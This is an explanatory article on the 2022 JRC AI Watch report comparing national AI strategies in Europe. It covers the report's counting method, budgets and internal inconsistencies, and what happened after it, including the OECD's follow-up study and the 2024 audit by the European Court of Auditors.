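# The 2022 edition of the AI Watch report "National strategies on Artificial Intelligence: A European perspective"

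## What is the report, and how was it made?

*National Strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Jorge Ricart, Van Roy and colleagues, compares government plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in the 27 European Union Member States, Norway and Switzerland. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, published it in May 2022 as the third edition of a series. A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for AI, the measures it plans and sometimes a budget. It has no force of law. The series was part of AI Watch, through which the JRC monitored AI development, uptake and policy in Europe between 2018 and 2022.

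The 2022 AI Watch report was meant to assess how the national strategies contributed to goals that the Commission and the Member States had agreed in 2021. Its method could only produce an inventory of what governments had written down, sorted under those goals. The inventory is useful to anyone who would otherwise have to read two dozen strategies, but it does not assess progress.

### The policy behind the report

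In April 2018 the EU Member States and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the European Commission proposed a European AI strategy. That December the Commission and the Member States agreed on a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, a programme of joint action on investment, data, skills and trust. One of the plan's key actions was to encourage every Member State to adopt a national strategy. The Commission also launched AI Watch that month. The Commission's *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* traces the service's monitoring role to the plan.

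Sources give different deadlines for national strategies. Chivot's *Where European AI Strategies Stand, and Where They Are Headed* gives mid-2019, as does Agence Europe's *Delay in development of national strategies on artificial intelligence*, a news item from February 2019, when Ireland already looked likely to miss the deadline. The summary of the first edition, the Joint Research Centre's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the end of 2019. Only 13 of the present 27 Member States had published a strategy by then, according to the dates listed in the second edition, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues, 2021). Ireland published its strategy in July 2021.

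The Commission published a White Paper with options for regulating AI in February 2020. On a single day in April 2021, it released its proposal for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and a revision of the Coordinated Plan, known as the 2021 Review. The Review's goals fall into four groups: the conditions that AI development needs, such as data and computing power; the path from research to the market; skills, trust and international outreach; and the use of AI in seven "high-impact" sectors, including health and agriculture. Jorge Ricart and colleagues organized their main chapter around these four groups and used the individual goals as the starting point for their tables.

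### Three editions

Vincent Van Roy, a JRC researcher, wrote the first edition, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), alone. He covered the strategies that Member States had published by February 2020 and promised an update every year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that also tracks AI policy, helped collect and analyse the material. By June 2021 the OECD had become a co-publisher. Van Roy and Fiammetta Rossetti of the JRC wrote the 2021 edition with Karine Perset and Laura Galindo-Romero of the OECD. They worked from a shared database of more than 650 AI policies and strategies in over 60 countries. Representatives of the Member States commented on the information and then formally validated it.

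The JRC was again the sole publisher of the 2022 edition. The lead author, Raquel Esther Jorge Ricart, was an independent researcher; Van Roy, Rossetti and Luca Tangi worked in the JRC's Digital Economy Unit. The 2021 edition had included more than 120 pages of separate country reports. The new team arranged nearly everything by theme and moved much of the national detail into long notes after the tables. Country factsheets appeared in an annex to a companion report, *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (2022), by Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues.

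The 2022 edition is a JRC technical report. It carries a disclaimer that its findings imply no policy position of the Commission and that the views are the writers' own. However, colleagues from DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy and a partner in AI Watch, commented at every stage of the drafting, and the Commission supplied information that led to extra categories in the tables. The JRC, itself part of the Commission, was comparing national governments with a plan that the Commission had drawn up with them, and those governments then commented on the result. This process probably made the facts more accurate, but it also made a harsh verdict unlikely, which matters when weighing the conclusion that the EU and its members are "on the right track".

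### From documents to counts

Jorge Ricart and colleagues read the national AI strategies, where they existed, and the separate plans that many governments had for data, cloud computing, open data, digital skills and start-ups. They also read the Recovery and Resilience Plans, in which Member States set out how they would spend their share of the EU's pandemic recovery money, and the related decisions of the Council of the EU. They drew on earlier JRC work too, mainly the 2021 edition. Some of the report's information predates 2022, possibly because it was carried over from that earlier work. For instance, the entry on Malta's open data portal gives its contents as of September 2018.

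They then turned the text into tables and counts. A typical table lists the countries and a handful of measures, most of them derived from the goals of the 2021 Review, and shows which countries have each measure or, in many columns, plan to have it. The report often states the totals in the form "so many countries have committed to or already have" a given measure. They compared the totals to see which goals the most countries were pursuing, and looked at how approaches differed among countries with the same mark in a table.

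In the last stage, they sent the complete draft to national contact points in every Member State and Norway. The replies included corrections and new data. For example, the comparison of countries interested in co-funding EU test facilities for AI is based on a published list from November 2021, but Denmark, Norway and Portugal added entries during the consultation. Readers cannot easily trace such additions to a public document.

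Recovery plans deal with far more than AI, so the authors needed a rule for when a mention counted. There were three ways to qualify:

- The plan has a section on AI.
- The plan has a general section on digital technology, and that section names AI as a tool for particular policy actions.
- The plan has neither, but another part of it refers to the design, use or deployment of AI or to evaluating an action with AI, or a specific action or budget line reflects the importance of AI to some goal.

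General remarks about AI did not count unless they came with an action, a roadmap, a budget or at least a commitment. This rule sensibly filters out rhetoric, but it sets no minimum size, so a scheme to detect money laundering or tax fraud with AI, such as those in the plans of Estonia and Greece, can earn a mark just as a national research programme does.

The authors applied the rule to 24 adopted recovery plans and left out Hungary, the Netherlands and Poland, which had no adopted plan at the time. But their notes on start-ups describe five measures in Hungary's plan, and their notes on testing cite Poland's, presumably from versions still awaiting approval.

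The report used a different test for priority sectors. A sector qualified if the strategy gave it a chapter, named it in a list of the most important fields, built it into one of the strategy's pillars, or mentioned it more than five times in connection with specific policies or budgets. Counting mentions makes sectors more likely to qualify in longer documents. A 100-page strategy will reach six mentions of farming more easily than a 20-page one, regardless of what either government plans to do for farmers.

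Different parts of the report have different cutoff dates, so anyone quoting a figure needs the date of the table it came from. The list of strategies goes up to 1 February 2022. Figures for some memberships, including those of an EU microelectronics project and an OECD expert group on AI, go up to 23 February. The table of priority sectors combines strategies up to December 2021 with comments from governments up to 18 April 2022.

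### What such a count can show

Many of the report's categories count stated plans and working programmes together. According to Jorge Ricart and colleagues, 26 countries had set up national test facilities for AI or had committed to creating them, and most of these cases were still commitments. The total includes both Bulgaria, which had promised to create a facility, and Denmark, which had an investment fund for testing AI in the public sector and performance contracts with seven research and technology institutes. The report separates plans from existing programmes in a few places, where the tables on research centres and on public-private partnerships mark plans with the letter P.

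Each country also counts once, whatever its size, so Malta weighs as much as Germany and the total gives no idea of scale.

Large gaps between totals probably reflect real differences. Eight countries had or planned a marketplace for AI tools, while 26 had built or promised test facilities, and only very loose coding could produce a gap that large by accident. A gap of one or two countries is less reliable, because each mark depends on someone's reading of a policy document, and a slightly stricter reader could easily reverse the order.

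None of the tables measures results, and the strategies contained little that could be used to measure them. Every government agreed that evaluation mattered, but only Finland, France and Hungary had provided a list of key performance indicators, the figures used to check later whether a policy has worked. Because the report's method does not check for results, a country could score well across the whole report without having trained an extra student or funded a single start-up.

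Another difficulty is that most of the strategies predate the goals they are compared with. The goals in the tables come from the April 2021 Review, but 18 of the 24 listed strategies were published earlier and had not been updated since. The 2018 Coordinated Plan had similar aims, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. If Sweden's May 2018 strategy lacks a measure from the Review, its age may be the only reason. Jorge Ricart and colleagues observed that strategies published after the Review matched its structure and goals more closely.

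### Which countries are in the numbers

The report covers 29 countries, but few of its figures include all of them. Norway takes part as an associated country and had published a strategy. Switzerland had none and did not intend to write one, while Belgium, Croatia, Greece and Romania were still working on theirs. AI Watch warns that countries without a strategy are missing from "a number of analyses", but they are not left out consistently. The table on skills has 26 rows and omits Croatia, Greece and Romania but includes Belgium and Switzerland. Belgium could be included because AI Watch used a report by the AI4Belgium coalition and the programmes of Belgium's regions in place of a national strategy. The report includes Greece and Croatia when it covers recovery plans.

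This makes the fractions in the text hard to interpret. "Half of the countries" may refer to 29 countries, to the 27 Member States or to those with a strategy, and the percentages in some tables leave out Norway and Switzerland where a column does not apply to them. The number 24 is especially easy to misread because it is both the number of published strategies (23 Member States and Norway) and the number of adopted recovery plans, which cover different sets of countries. Poland had a strategy but no adopted recovery plan, while Romania had an adopted recovery plan but no strategy.

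### After 2022

AI Watch ended in the year the report came out. On its *AI Watch* page, last updated in May 2026, the European Commission describes the service as a project of 2018 to 2022 and directs readers to the Scientific AI Hub, where the JRC now presents its AI research. Two of the old dashboards are still online with data last updated in 2020. The page lists the 2022 edition among the project's key outcomes and mentions no later one, so the yearly updates that Van Roy had announced seem to have stopped with this third edition.

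In 2024, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported on the wider policy. It found that EU measures on AI were not well coordinated with those of the Member States and that investment was not monitored systematically.

The nearest thing to a successor is the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), which the Commission funded and announced in *Insights from the implementation of the EU Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. It also covers what Member States have done under the Coordinated Plan, but its method is different. The OECD combined desk research with a survey that all 27 governments answered between July and October 2024, then interviewed officials from 23 of them about gaps and inconsistencies in the answers.

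This let the team ask about things that strategy documents seldom cover, such as whether anyone had checked if the strategy worked. More than half of the governments said they had evaluated theirs, though relatively few had published the results. The evidence is still largely what governments report about themselves, and the level of detail varies widely between countries. The comparison no longer includes Norway and Switzerland.

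## Which strategies were new or revised, and what money stood behind them?

Between June 2021 and February 2022, Austria, Ireland and Italy published their first national AI strategies, while France and Finland revised theirs. The three new strategies raised the number of Member States with one from 20 to 23, not counting Norway, which already had a strategy. Some governments gave their strategy a budget, and others only listed grants they had already paid. The figures cover such different things that Jorge Ricart and colleagues gave no total for funding.

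### The count

Belgium, Croatia, Greece and Romania were the only Member States still without a national strategy, though Belgium had the AI4Belgium report and regional plans for Flanders and Wallonia, all from 2019. The Flemish plan had a clearer budget than most national strategies: EUR 32 million a year, with 15 million for bringing AI into companies, 12 million for basic research and 5 million for training, ethics and outreach.

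The count of revisions is less certain. Jorge Ricart and colleagues credited Cyprus, Finland, France and Germany with updated editions. The OECD's survey of the Member States (2025) lists only one Cypriot strategy, from 2020, with an update still under way. It also lists a 2021 update for Estonia, which is not among the JRC's four. Governments publish action plans, second phases and progress reports, and the count depends on which of these are treated as revised strategies.

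### Austria, Ireland and Italy

The Austrian government published *Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030* in August 2021, or in September according to *National AI Strategies* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2023). It wanted to keep AI within European fundamental rights and the coming EU law, to make Austria a recognised place for AI research in selected fields, and to support AI through education, a competitive business environment and a more modern administration. The annex covers a wide range of fields, including climate, energy, mobility, manufacturing, farming, construction, health, the arts and education. A working group of ministries, the AI Policy Forum, was to carry out the measures and develop the strategy further. In the public sector, according to Tangi and colleagues, each federal ministry was to write its own data plan, and an impact assessment was to come before any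 use of AI.

Ireland's *AI – Here for Good* (July 2021) has three pillars: public trust, economic and social benefit, and "enablers" such as research, skills and data infrastructure. Each pillar has a roadmap that assigns actions to government departments, state agencies or other bodies. The government also planned to appoint an AI Ambassador to lead a national conversation about AI. It planned to set up an Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum as well, where Irish companies, multinationals and outside experts would advise on how to get businesses to adopt digital technology.

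Italy's strategy, from November 2021, covers only 2022 to 2024 and is the most concrete of the three. Three government departments wrote it together. They set six objectives:

- stronger frontier research;
- less fragmented research;
- human-centred and trustworthy AI;
- more AI-based innovation;
- AI-driven policies and services in the public sector;
- more AI talent.

Italy's strategy listed 24 initiatives in three areas (talent and skills, research, and applications), with possible sources of funding for each. The first of its five guiding principles was alignment with the 2021 Review, which helps explain why newer strategies fitted the JRC's tables better.

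### France and Finland

France published its first strategy, *AI for Humanity*, in March 2018 and its second phase in November 2021. The first phase focused on research and computing capacity, according to the OECD, and the second on the use of AI across the economy, especially in small and medium-sized firms. The government wanted to expand AI education and training, speed up deployment, and make France a leader in embedded AI, which runs inside machines and devices, and in trustworthy AI for critical systems.

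The Finnish document is a progress report: the second interim report of a government programme called Artificial Intelligence 4.0, published in December 2021. Jorge Ricart and colleagues treated it as an update of Finland's first AI roadmap, from 2017. It is narrower than a national strategy usually is. The programme is about industry, above all smaller industrial firms, and about combining digital technology with the green transition by 2030. Its four objectives are:

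- investment in advanced technologies;
- support for companies that develop digital technology with economic, social and environmental benefits;
- a larger number of digitally advanced industrial firms;
- more Finnish influence on EU strategies for AI, data and industry.

Five working groups were to turn these into measures and indicators.

Other sources date Finland's update differently. Tangi and colleagues give 2019, and the OECD gives 2020. If either date is right, France was the only country that revised its strategy between the JRC's second and third editions.

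### Promises to check progress

Every government said it would adjust its measures regularly, but few said when. The Czech Republic, Ireland and Poland promised to monitor their strategies every year, and Hungary and Spain promised to revise theirs every two years. The JRC report gives Finland's next date as both "spring 2020" and spring 2023. Only the second can be right, since the programme's interim report came out in December 2021.

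Countries were slow to make the regular revisions they had promised. Spain and Hungary published strategies in 2020. Spain updated its strategy in 2024, and Hungary was still working on an update at the end of that year, according to the OECD. Ireland did produce a progress report and a "refresh" of its strategy in 2024.

By the end of 2024, the use of key performance indicators had spread, but France was the only one of the three early adopters (the others were Finland and Hungary) that the OECD described as tracking indicators tied to its AI strategy. Finland followed AI within its general digital strategy, without separate AI indicators, and the OECD had no information for Hungary. Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Malta, Romania, Slovenia and Spain had set up such tracking or planned to, which, with France, makes fewer than half of the Member States.

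Governments differ in what they track. Austria's follows 65 measures and counts 55 as complete, while Malta's follows 72 action points. Counts like these show whether officials carried out their plans, but not whether AI research or business improved as a result. Spain goes further by reviewing indicators of each project's impact every quarter and reporting to the Council of Ministers once a year.

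### The strategies since 2022

Two of the four missing countries have since adopted a strategy. Belgium published a National Convergence Plan for the Development of AI in 2022, and Romania followed in 2024 with a strategy for 2024 to 2027. Greece adopted a "blueprint" in 2024 but was still preparing a strategy that December. The OECD notes that Croatia had been drafting its plan since 2020. In an announcement that appears to date from early 2026, the Croatian government promised to consult the public on the draft and adopt the plan that year. The draft runs to 2032, and more than 150 experts worked on it.

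With Belgium and Romania added, the total should have risen from 23 to 25. The OECD counted only 24 in December 2024 because, unlike the JRC, it classified Slovakia as having no strategy. In the OECD's view, the Slovak government was still combining several digital policy documents into an AI strategy. This difference probably explains why the European Court of Auditors still found four countries without a strategy in May 2024, two years after Belgium's plan. By the OECD's classification, the four would be Croatia, Greece, Romania and Slovakia.

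These five strategies have all since changed. Austria added an implementation plan in 2024. Ireland updated its strategy that year to cover the AI Act, AI's effects on different industries and awareness among small firms. The Irish government did set up the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum. Italy revised its strategy in 2024 to expand AI infrastructure and fund adoption. (The OECD dates the original Italian strategy to 2020, perhaps because of an earlier draft.) France added measures on generative AI, which produces text and images, in 2023. Finland merged its AI policy into a general digital plan, the Digital Compass, which runs to 2030.

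Other countries have since replaced their strategies too. Luxembourg launched a new one in May 2025, and Slovenia adopted a strategy up to 2030 on 5 March 2026, according to the Government of Slovenia's *193rd regular session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia* (2026). About half of the Member States told the OECD that generative AI had prompted them to revise their strategies. The 2022 edition records what governments planned before generative AI became a public concern, so a reader looking for a government's present plans needs its current strategy.

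Switzerland is outside the OECD's comparison, but its national audit office took part in a joint review with 11 others, including those of France, Italy and Poland. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), which presents the results, concludes that countries advance faster when they develop strategy, funding, governance, data, skills and controls together.

### National budgets

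Jorge Ricart and colleagues cover investment country by country in a short chapter. The figures have little in common, as the entries below show.

| Country | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | EUR 5 billion, raised from 3 billion | 2019–2025 | Government money for the strategy |
| France | EUR 2.22 billion | 2021–2025 | Second phase, including EUR 506 million of private money |
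| Spain | EUR 600 million | 2021–2023 | Money set aside in the strategy |
| Slovenia | EUR 110 million | Until 2025 | Public funding for the national AI programme |
| Austria | EUR 910 million | 2012–2020 | Research support already paid |
| Ireland | EUR 500 million | Until 2025 | A fund for cross-border investment on the island, not only in AI |

Adding up this column would combine past spending with plans and private money with public, and would count some money twice. Spain's recovery plan devotes EUR 500 million to AI, which probably overlaps with the EUR 600 million in its AI strategy because the government built the strategy into the plan. The EUR 3.3 billion of private investment that Spain expected to attract was not budgeted. In France, the first phase had EUR 1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and the second began in 2021, so the two phases overlap by two years.

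The size of a budget is also a poor measure of effort. Germany's EUR 5 billion is 45 times Slovenia's EUR 110 million, but it amounts to about EUR 60 per inhabitant over seven years, compared with about EUR 50 over roughly five years in Slovenia.

Several entries contain errors or do not add up, so nobody should quote them without checking:

- **Portugal.** The chapter gives the digital part of the recovery plan as "EUR 2.46 million". Its five components are 650, 406, 267, 578 and 559 million, which make EUR 2.46 billion. The money covers all digital measures, including those for schools and public finance, so it is not an AI budget even after correction.
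- **Italy.** The strategy was to receive "EUR 14.650 million" from the recovery plan and EUR 215 million from the state budget. Elsewhere the chapter uses a point for decimals, which would give EUR 14.65 million, a strangely small sum for 24 initiatives. Italians use a point to separate thousands, which would give EUR 14.65 billion, almost three times Germany's budget. The odd final zero suggests the larger number, perhaps covering digital and research measures in which AI is only one element, but nothing else in the chapter settles the matter.
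- **France.** The EUR 1.5 billion of public money and EUR 506 million of private money come to about EUR 2.01 billion, some 210 million less than the stated total. The chapter also breaks the public money down by source: EUR 648 million, "more than EUR 700 million" and EUR 288 million. If the middle figure is really about EUR 780 million, everything adds up to 2.22 billion, and the 1.5 billion is a loose rounding of 1.7.
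- **Denmark.** The chapter converts 60 million kroner into EUR 9.2 million and 100 million kroner into EUR 13.4 million. These use different exchange rates. At the second, which is close to the krone's long-standing rate against the euro, the 60 million earmarked for the strategy is worth about EUR 8 million.

Careless editing is only part of the difficulty. The OECD found that only 12 of the 27 Member States had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy in late 2024. The others paid for AI through separate ministries or general digital programmes. EU programmes do not label AI spending separately either, which the OECD says makes it hard to track budgets or compare countries.

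### The EUR 20 billion target

Before turning to national budgets, Jorge Ricart and colleagues quoted a figure for the whole EU. Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski of the JRC had used Eurostat data to estimate that companies and governments together invested EUR 7.9 to 9 billion in AI in 2019, including spending on skills, research, data and equipment. That is 40 to 45% of the EUR 20 billion a year that the EU wanted to reach during the 2020s. More than half of the money went to labour and human capital.

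Investment had grown by EUR 2.1 to 2.5 billion since 2018, or about 39%. If the EU kept up this pace, according to the chapter, it would invest EUR 22.4 billion in 2025 and beat the target by over 10%. "Pace" here must mean a fixed amount each year. Starting from the middle of the 2019 range, EUR 8.45 billion, six yearly increases of about 2.3 billion give roughly 22.4 billion. Growth of 39% every year would give a very different result:

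8.45 × 1.39⁶ ≈ 61 billion

It would also carry the EU past EUR 20 billion in 2022. Assuming a fixed yearly increase is more cautious, and reasonable after a single year of data. But it implies that growth slows from 39% to about 12% a year by 2025, which a reader would not guess from seeing "39%" next to "this growth pace".

According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, investment in the EU in 2023 was about EUR 257 billion, within a range of 220 to 294 billion, and 73% of it was private. That total is about 30 times the JRC's figure for 2019. If the two figures were comparable, investment would have more than doubled every year. The OECD does report a marked acceleration after 2019, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in method.

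The OECD's *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, a working paper prepared with the Commission, explains that method. It starts from economy-wide spending on items such as software, telecommunications equipment, specialists' pay and corporate training, then uses patents, academic programmes and workforce statistics to estimate the share that belongs to AI. Because the starting amounts are so large, the result depends heavily on that share. The low and high estimates for 2023 differ by EUR 74 billion, more than three times the annual target. EU investment is almost 13 times the target on this measure, but on the JRC's measure it was less than half the target in 2019. The target was set without an agreed way to choose between the two measures.

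### The 2024 audit

The European Court of Auditors, in its audit of EU AI policy, also criticised the investment targets as vague and outdated, since they had not changed since 2018, and found it unclear how much each Member State was supposed to contribute. It said coordination with national governments was weak because the Commission lacked information and the means to steer them. The EU had met its first goal of EUR 20 billion over the three years from 2018 to 2020, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*. But the auditors noted estimates that its investment gap with the United States had more than doubled in that time to over EUR 10 billion, which could be read as either an annual figure or a total.

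The auditors were also dissatisfied with the EU's own spending. The Commission had increased research funding but had not attracted much more private money, and test facilities and shared data spaces had been slow to start. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) puts the underspending at EUR 600 million and attributes it to the delayed start of the EU's research programme in 2021.

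The European Commission (2024) defended its record, arguing that the Coordinated Plan had evidently succeeded because 23 Member States had adopted strategies, even if some were late. It also reported more than EUR 3 billion of EU funding for AI in calls for proposals in 2021 and 2022, above the planned EUR 1 billion a year. The number of strategies shows that governments responded to the Commission's request, but it is weak evidence that the plans led to coordinated investment, which was the auditors' question. The Commission in effect accepted the criticism of monitoring, since it had begun work with the OECD in 2023 on a new system to follow national strategies and investment, building on AI Watch.

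The national governments largely agreed with the auditors. In a draft response quoted in Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI*, they wrote that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for a revised Coordinated Plan. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions* (2024) followed on 5 November.

The announced sums have since grown much larger. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the EU presented a target of EUR 200 billion, and it later announced a further EUR 100 billion. Open Future's *From frameworks to factories* (2026) discusses whether anyone can verify these claims.

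## How did the policy areas change from the 2021 edition?

Jorge Ricart and colleagues dropped the five policy areas of the 2021 edition and arranged their comparison under the four groups of goals in the 2021 Review, but they kept most of the subjects. The bigger change is that the 2022 edition gives a number for nearly everything, whereas Van Roy and colleagues had mostly written in 2021 that "many" or "most" countries had a certain policy. The numbers are not evidence of progress since 2021, because the categories changed too and only five governments issued a new or revised strategy between the two editions.

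### The two frameworks

The 2021 edition, by Van Roy and colleagues, used policy areas that fitted both the 2018 Coordinated Plan and the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The 2022 edition, which the OECD no longer co-published, followed the EU's own plan.

| Area in the 2021 edition | What it covered | Place in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Education, lifelong learning, forecasts of skill needs | Skills, under "AI works for people" |
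| From the lab to the market | Research, business funding, testing, AI in public services | Mostly the group of the same name; public services are now a high-impact sector |
| Networking | Partnerships, innovation hubs, foreign talent, publicity | Partnerships and hubs under "lab to market"; talent and publicity under international outreach |
| Regulation | Ethics, legislation, standards | Mainly the chapter on trust |
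| Infrastructure | Data, computing, telecommunications | Enabling conditions, with more on cloud computing and semiconductors |
| Climate and COVID-19 | AI projects in response to each | Climate is a high-impact sector; COVID-19 has no section |
| Country reports | All 29 countries, one by one | Notes after the tables and a chapter on investment |
| No equivalent | | Recovery plans and a table of priority sectors |

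Networking was the only policy area that the 2022 edition broke up completely. The comparison no longer covered broadband and 5G networks, or the maps of AI companies and laboratories that six governments had drawn up. It also dropped the material on the pandemic, in which Van Roy and colleagues had described chatbots that answered questions about the virus, software that checked chest X-rays for signs of it, and supercomputers that searched for treatments. In the 2022 comparison, the pandemic was relevant mainly as the reason for the recovery money.

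### Data, computing and research

Twenty-two countries had or planned data spaces. A data space lets organisations in a field such as health or transport share data under common rules. The team counted only initiatives that used the term. Only a few countries, such as Denmark and France, had started before the Commission proposed common European data spaces. Most of the others probably followed the Commission, at least in using the term. Twenty-one countries had or promised a separate data strategy, and 14 had one for cloud computing.

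Twenty-six countries had computing policies or had committed to them. Most wanted to enlarge their existing computing centres. Hungary, for instance, aimed for a capacity of 5 petaflops (5 million billion calculations a second) in 2022. Luxembourg was building its first supercomputer of this kind, MeluXina, with about EUR 30 million of national and EU money. Sixteen recovery plans set money aside for computing or at least acknowledged the need for it.

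The same number, 26, had national public-private partnerships or planned to create or strengthen them. Most cover several technologies, and they differ greatly in size. The Netherlands AI Coalition had more than 400 participants and a share of EUR 276 million for the first phase of its programme. Lithuania committed to a partnership between AI companies and schoolchildren.

Seventeen countries had at least one national centre of research excellence that worked on AI, and five more planned one. Only about ten countries had a centre that worked exclusively on AI. Germany had six competence centres for AI research, and France had four interdisciplinary institutes. Basic research was the most common AI topic in the recovery plans (14 countries), ahead of public administration (10).

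### Testing, start-ups and skills

Of the 26 countries with test facilities or plans for them, ten wanted facilities for transport, eight for health care and seven for farming. Twenty-five countries had or planned policies to support start-ups, usually through direct funding. Lithuania planned to help 50 start-ups develop at least 20 types of AI prototype. France wanted ten times as many "deeptech" start-ups (those that build on new scientific research) by 2026. It set aside EUR 40 million for this, including EUR 25 million of public money.

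Every country in the skills table had measures for universities, and most had some for primary and secondary schools. Estonia, Luxembourg and Poland also planned to teach computational thinking at preschool. Some measures were compulsory, such as Austria's plan to make basic digital education a secondary-school subject. Others were much lighter, such as Malta's plan for "challenges" in primary schools with no mandatory course.

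At least 12 countries had measures for teachers, at least 11 for workers whose jobs were at risk of automation, and at least nine for civil servants. The training for teachers mostly covered general digital skills, so the figure of 12 overstates how many countries were preparing teachers for AI.

### Priority sectors

Jorge Ricart and colleagues compared each country's priorities with the seven high-impact sectors of the 2021 Review.

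| Sector | Countries giving it priority | On the Review's list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate and environment | 26 | Yes |
| Health | 25 | Yes |
| Public sector | 25 | Yes |
| Education | 21 | No |
| Mobility and transport | 20 | Yes |
| Agriculture | 15 | Yes |
| Manufacturing | 15 | No |
| Robotics | 10 | Yes |

The Review's seventh sector, law enforcement, migration and asylum, had hardly any support.

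A sector qualified if it had more than five mentions tied to policies or budgets, so the count favours subjects that every strategy has to discuss. All of the strategies had a section on skills, so schools and universities come up often, whether the government wants AI in the classroom or only more AI graduates. This may help explain why education came fourth even though the Review leaves it out. Some of the interest was in using AI to teach. Slovenia, for example, had research projects on AI in history, music and geography lessons. But Jorge Ricart and colleagues do not explain how they distinguished using AI in teaching from training more AI graduates.

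A policy area could rank high even if many governments were doing little about it. Climate came first with 26 countries, but only 17 were planning or carrying out measures on AI and sustainability, and five of them had large sets of measures. The count of 17 is uncertain because Poland is listed both among the countries with targeted measures and among those that acknowledged the subject without setting out any steps. Portugal is missing from both lists, although it had an AI centre making predictions about the Atlantic Ocean.

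### Why so many counts stop at 26

According to the sector chapter, 26 "countries with a national AI strategy" gave priority to climate, but only 24 countries had a strategy. The other two seem to be Belgium and Switzerland, which the skills table includes alongside those 24. If the sector table covers the same 26 countries, then all of them gave priority to climate.

The 26 countries with computing policies are 24 Member States, Norway and Switzerland. The report also counts 26 countries for partnerships, test facilities and, in one version, open data. In most of these cases, the missing Member States are probably Croatia, Greece and Romania, for which the team had neither a national strategy nor a substitute like Belgium's AI4Belgium report. A measure that every country in the sample has or has promised can't be used to distinguish between them.

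A total of 26 countries sometimes depended on generous marking. The note on testing and experimentation facilities (TEFs) in the Netherlands reads "No committed TEFs in the national AI strategy" and then mentions an experimental law on self-driving vehicles. Without the Netherlands and the three countries that had no strategy (Croatia, Greece and Romania), the total could be at most 25. So the report must have given a mark either to the Netherlands, despite that note, or to a country without a strategy.

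### Figures that contradict each other

Several totals differ between the summary and the main text. According to the summary, 12 countries had research centres and eight planned them, while the main text gives 17 and five. A footnote to the main text still lists eight countries with plans: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain. The summary gives 20 countries planning computing infrastructure and the main text gives 26, but the summary's wording also covers data management and open data. The summary gives "almost twenty" countries with data spaces and public data frameworks, while the main text gives 22 with data spaces.

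Late feedback from governments could explain this pattern, though this is conjecture. If the team used it to correct the tables and the main text but forgot the summary and some footnotes, the older figures would be lower for data, computing and existing research centres, as they are. The older figure for planned centres would be higher, because some plans would have since become existing centres. Slovenia is a likely example, since the footnote lists it as planning a centre, while the main text lists a research centre there under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. If this explanation is right, the main text of the 2022 edition is a better source to quote than the summary.

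Other contradictions are within the main text:

- A single page gives both 25 and 26 as the number of countries that have open data policies or plan them.
- Manufacturing test facilities have a total of four in one place and eight in another, and those for smart cities have five and seven.
- Twenty-eight countries supposedly refer to an EU electronics partnership "in their national AI strategies". The table behind this figure draws on the partnership's list of government representatives, so it probably shows which countries belonged to the partnership.
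- Either eight or nine recovery plans mention AI start-ups. The text names nine countries, including Hungary, whose plan the team had said it would leave out. Removing Hungary gives eight.
- Norway's entry in the skills table describes a EUR 200 million training scheme called STAP, which is Dutch. The chapter on investment correctly lists it under the Netherlands.

The treatment of mobility is the most confusing, because the report contradicts itself about the Review, the standard against which it compares national priorities. Jorge Ricart and colleagues twice list mobility among the Review's seven high-impact sectors, but then write that the Review does not give it high priority and present the 20 countries that favour it as going beyond the EU's plan. The remark may have been carried over by mistake from the chapter on testing, which uses a separate list of priority sectors for test facilities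 that leaves out mobility. Counting mobility, national priorities look closer to the Review than the text suggests, since its list includes all of the top five sectors but education.

The 2021 edition also contains such slips. It says that eight Member States were still drafting a strategy but names seven, which is the correct number. However, it gives fewer totals, so there is less room for inconsistencies.

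### Why the editions cannot be subtracted

In the 2021 edition, Van Roy and colleagues reported that all 29 countries had open data portals and supported access to high-performance computing. The 2022 totals are lower by three or four countries for open data and by three for computing, but no country had given up either within the year. The totals differ because the 2021 team described portals and general support, while the 2022 team marked policies in a particular set of documents.

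Teaching about AI and the environment is a similar case. The 2021 edition cites a JRC study that found only one programme combining the two subjects among 1,032 AI education programmes. The 2022 edition lists eight countries that "comply" with the goal of creating university curricula on the subject. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a number of programmes and the second is a number of countries. The eight also include Belgium, whose contribution was optional online courses for secondary schools.

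Most of the apparent change in priority sectors comes from the 2022 edition's new categories and new counting rule. The most common sectors in 2021 were manufacturing, agriculture, health care, transport and energy; in 2022 climate came first, and manufacturing was well behind education. But only five strategies were new or revised between the two editions, so at most five countries could have changed their priorities in those documents. The 2021 edition also covered climate in a separate section, outside its list of sectors.

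The best evidence of change between the editions comes from membership and funding records, which do not require interpreting a strategy. The number of Member States in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum of governments and experts, rose from seven in May 2021 to 12 in the 2022 edition. Four Member States took part in the EU's first joint microelectronics project, approved in 2018, and about 20 signed up for the one that governments put forward in December 2021. The recovery plans were also a new source of funding. Fourteen included money for cloud computing, and 17 mentioned innovation hubs or, less often, test facilities. When a call for EU-backed hubs opened in November 2021, governments had already chosen their candidates, including seven from Finland and 16 from Portugal.

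### Later measurements

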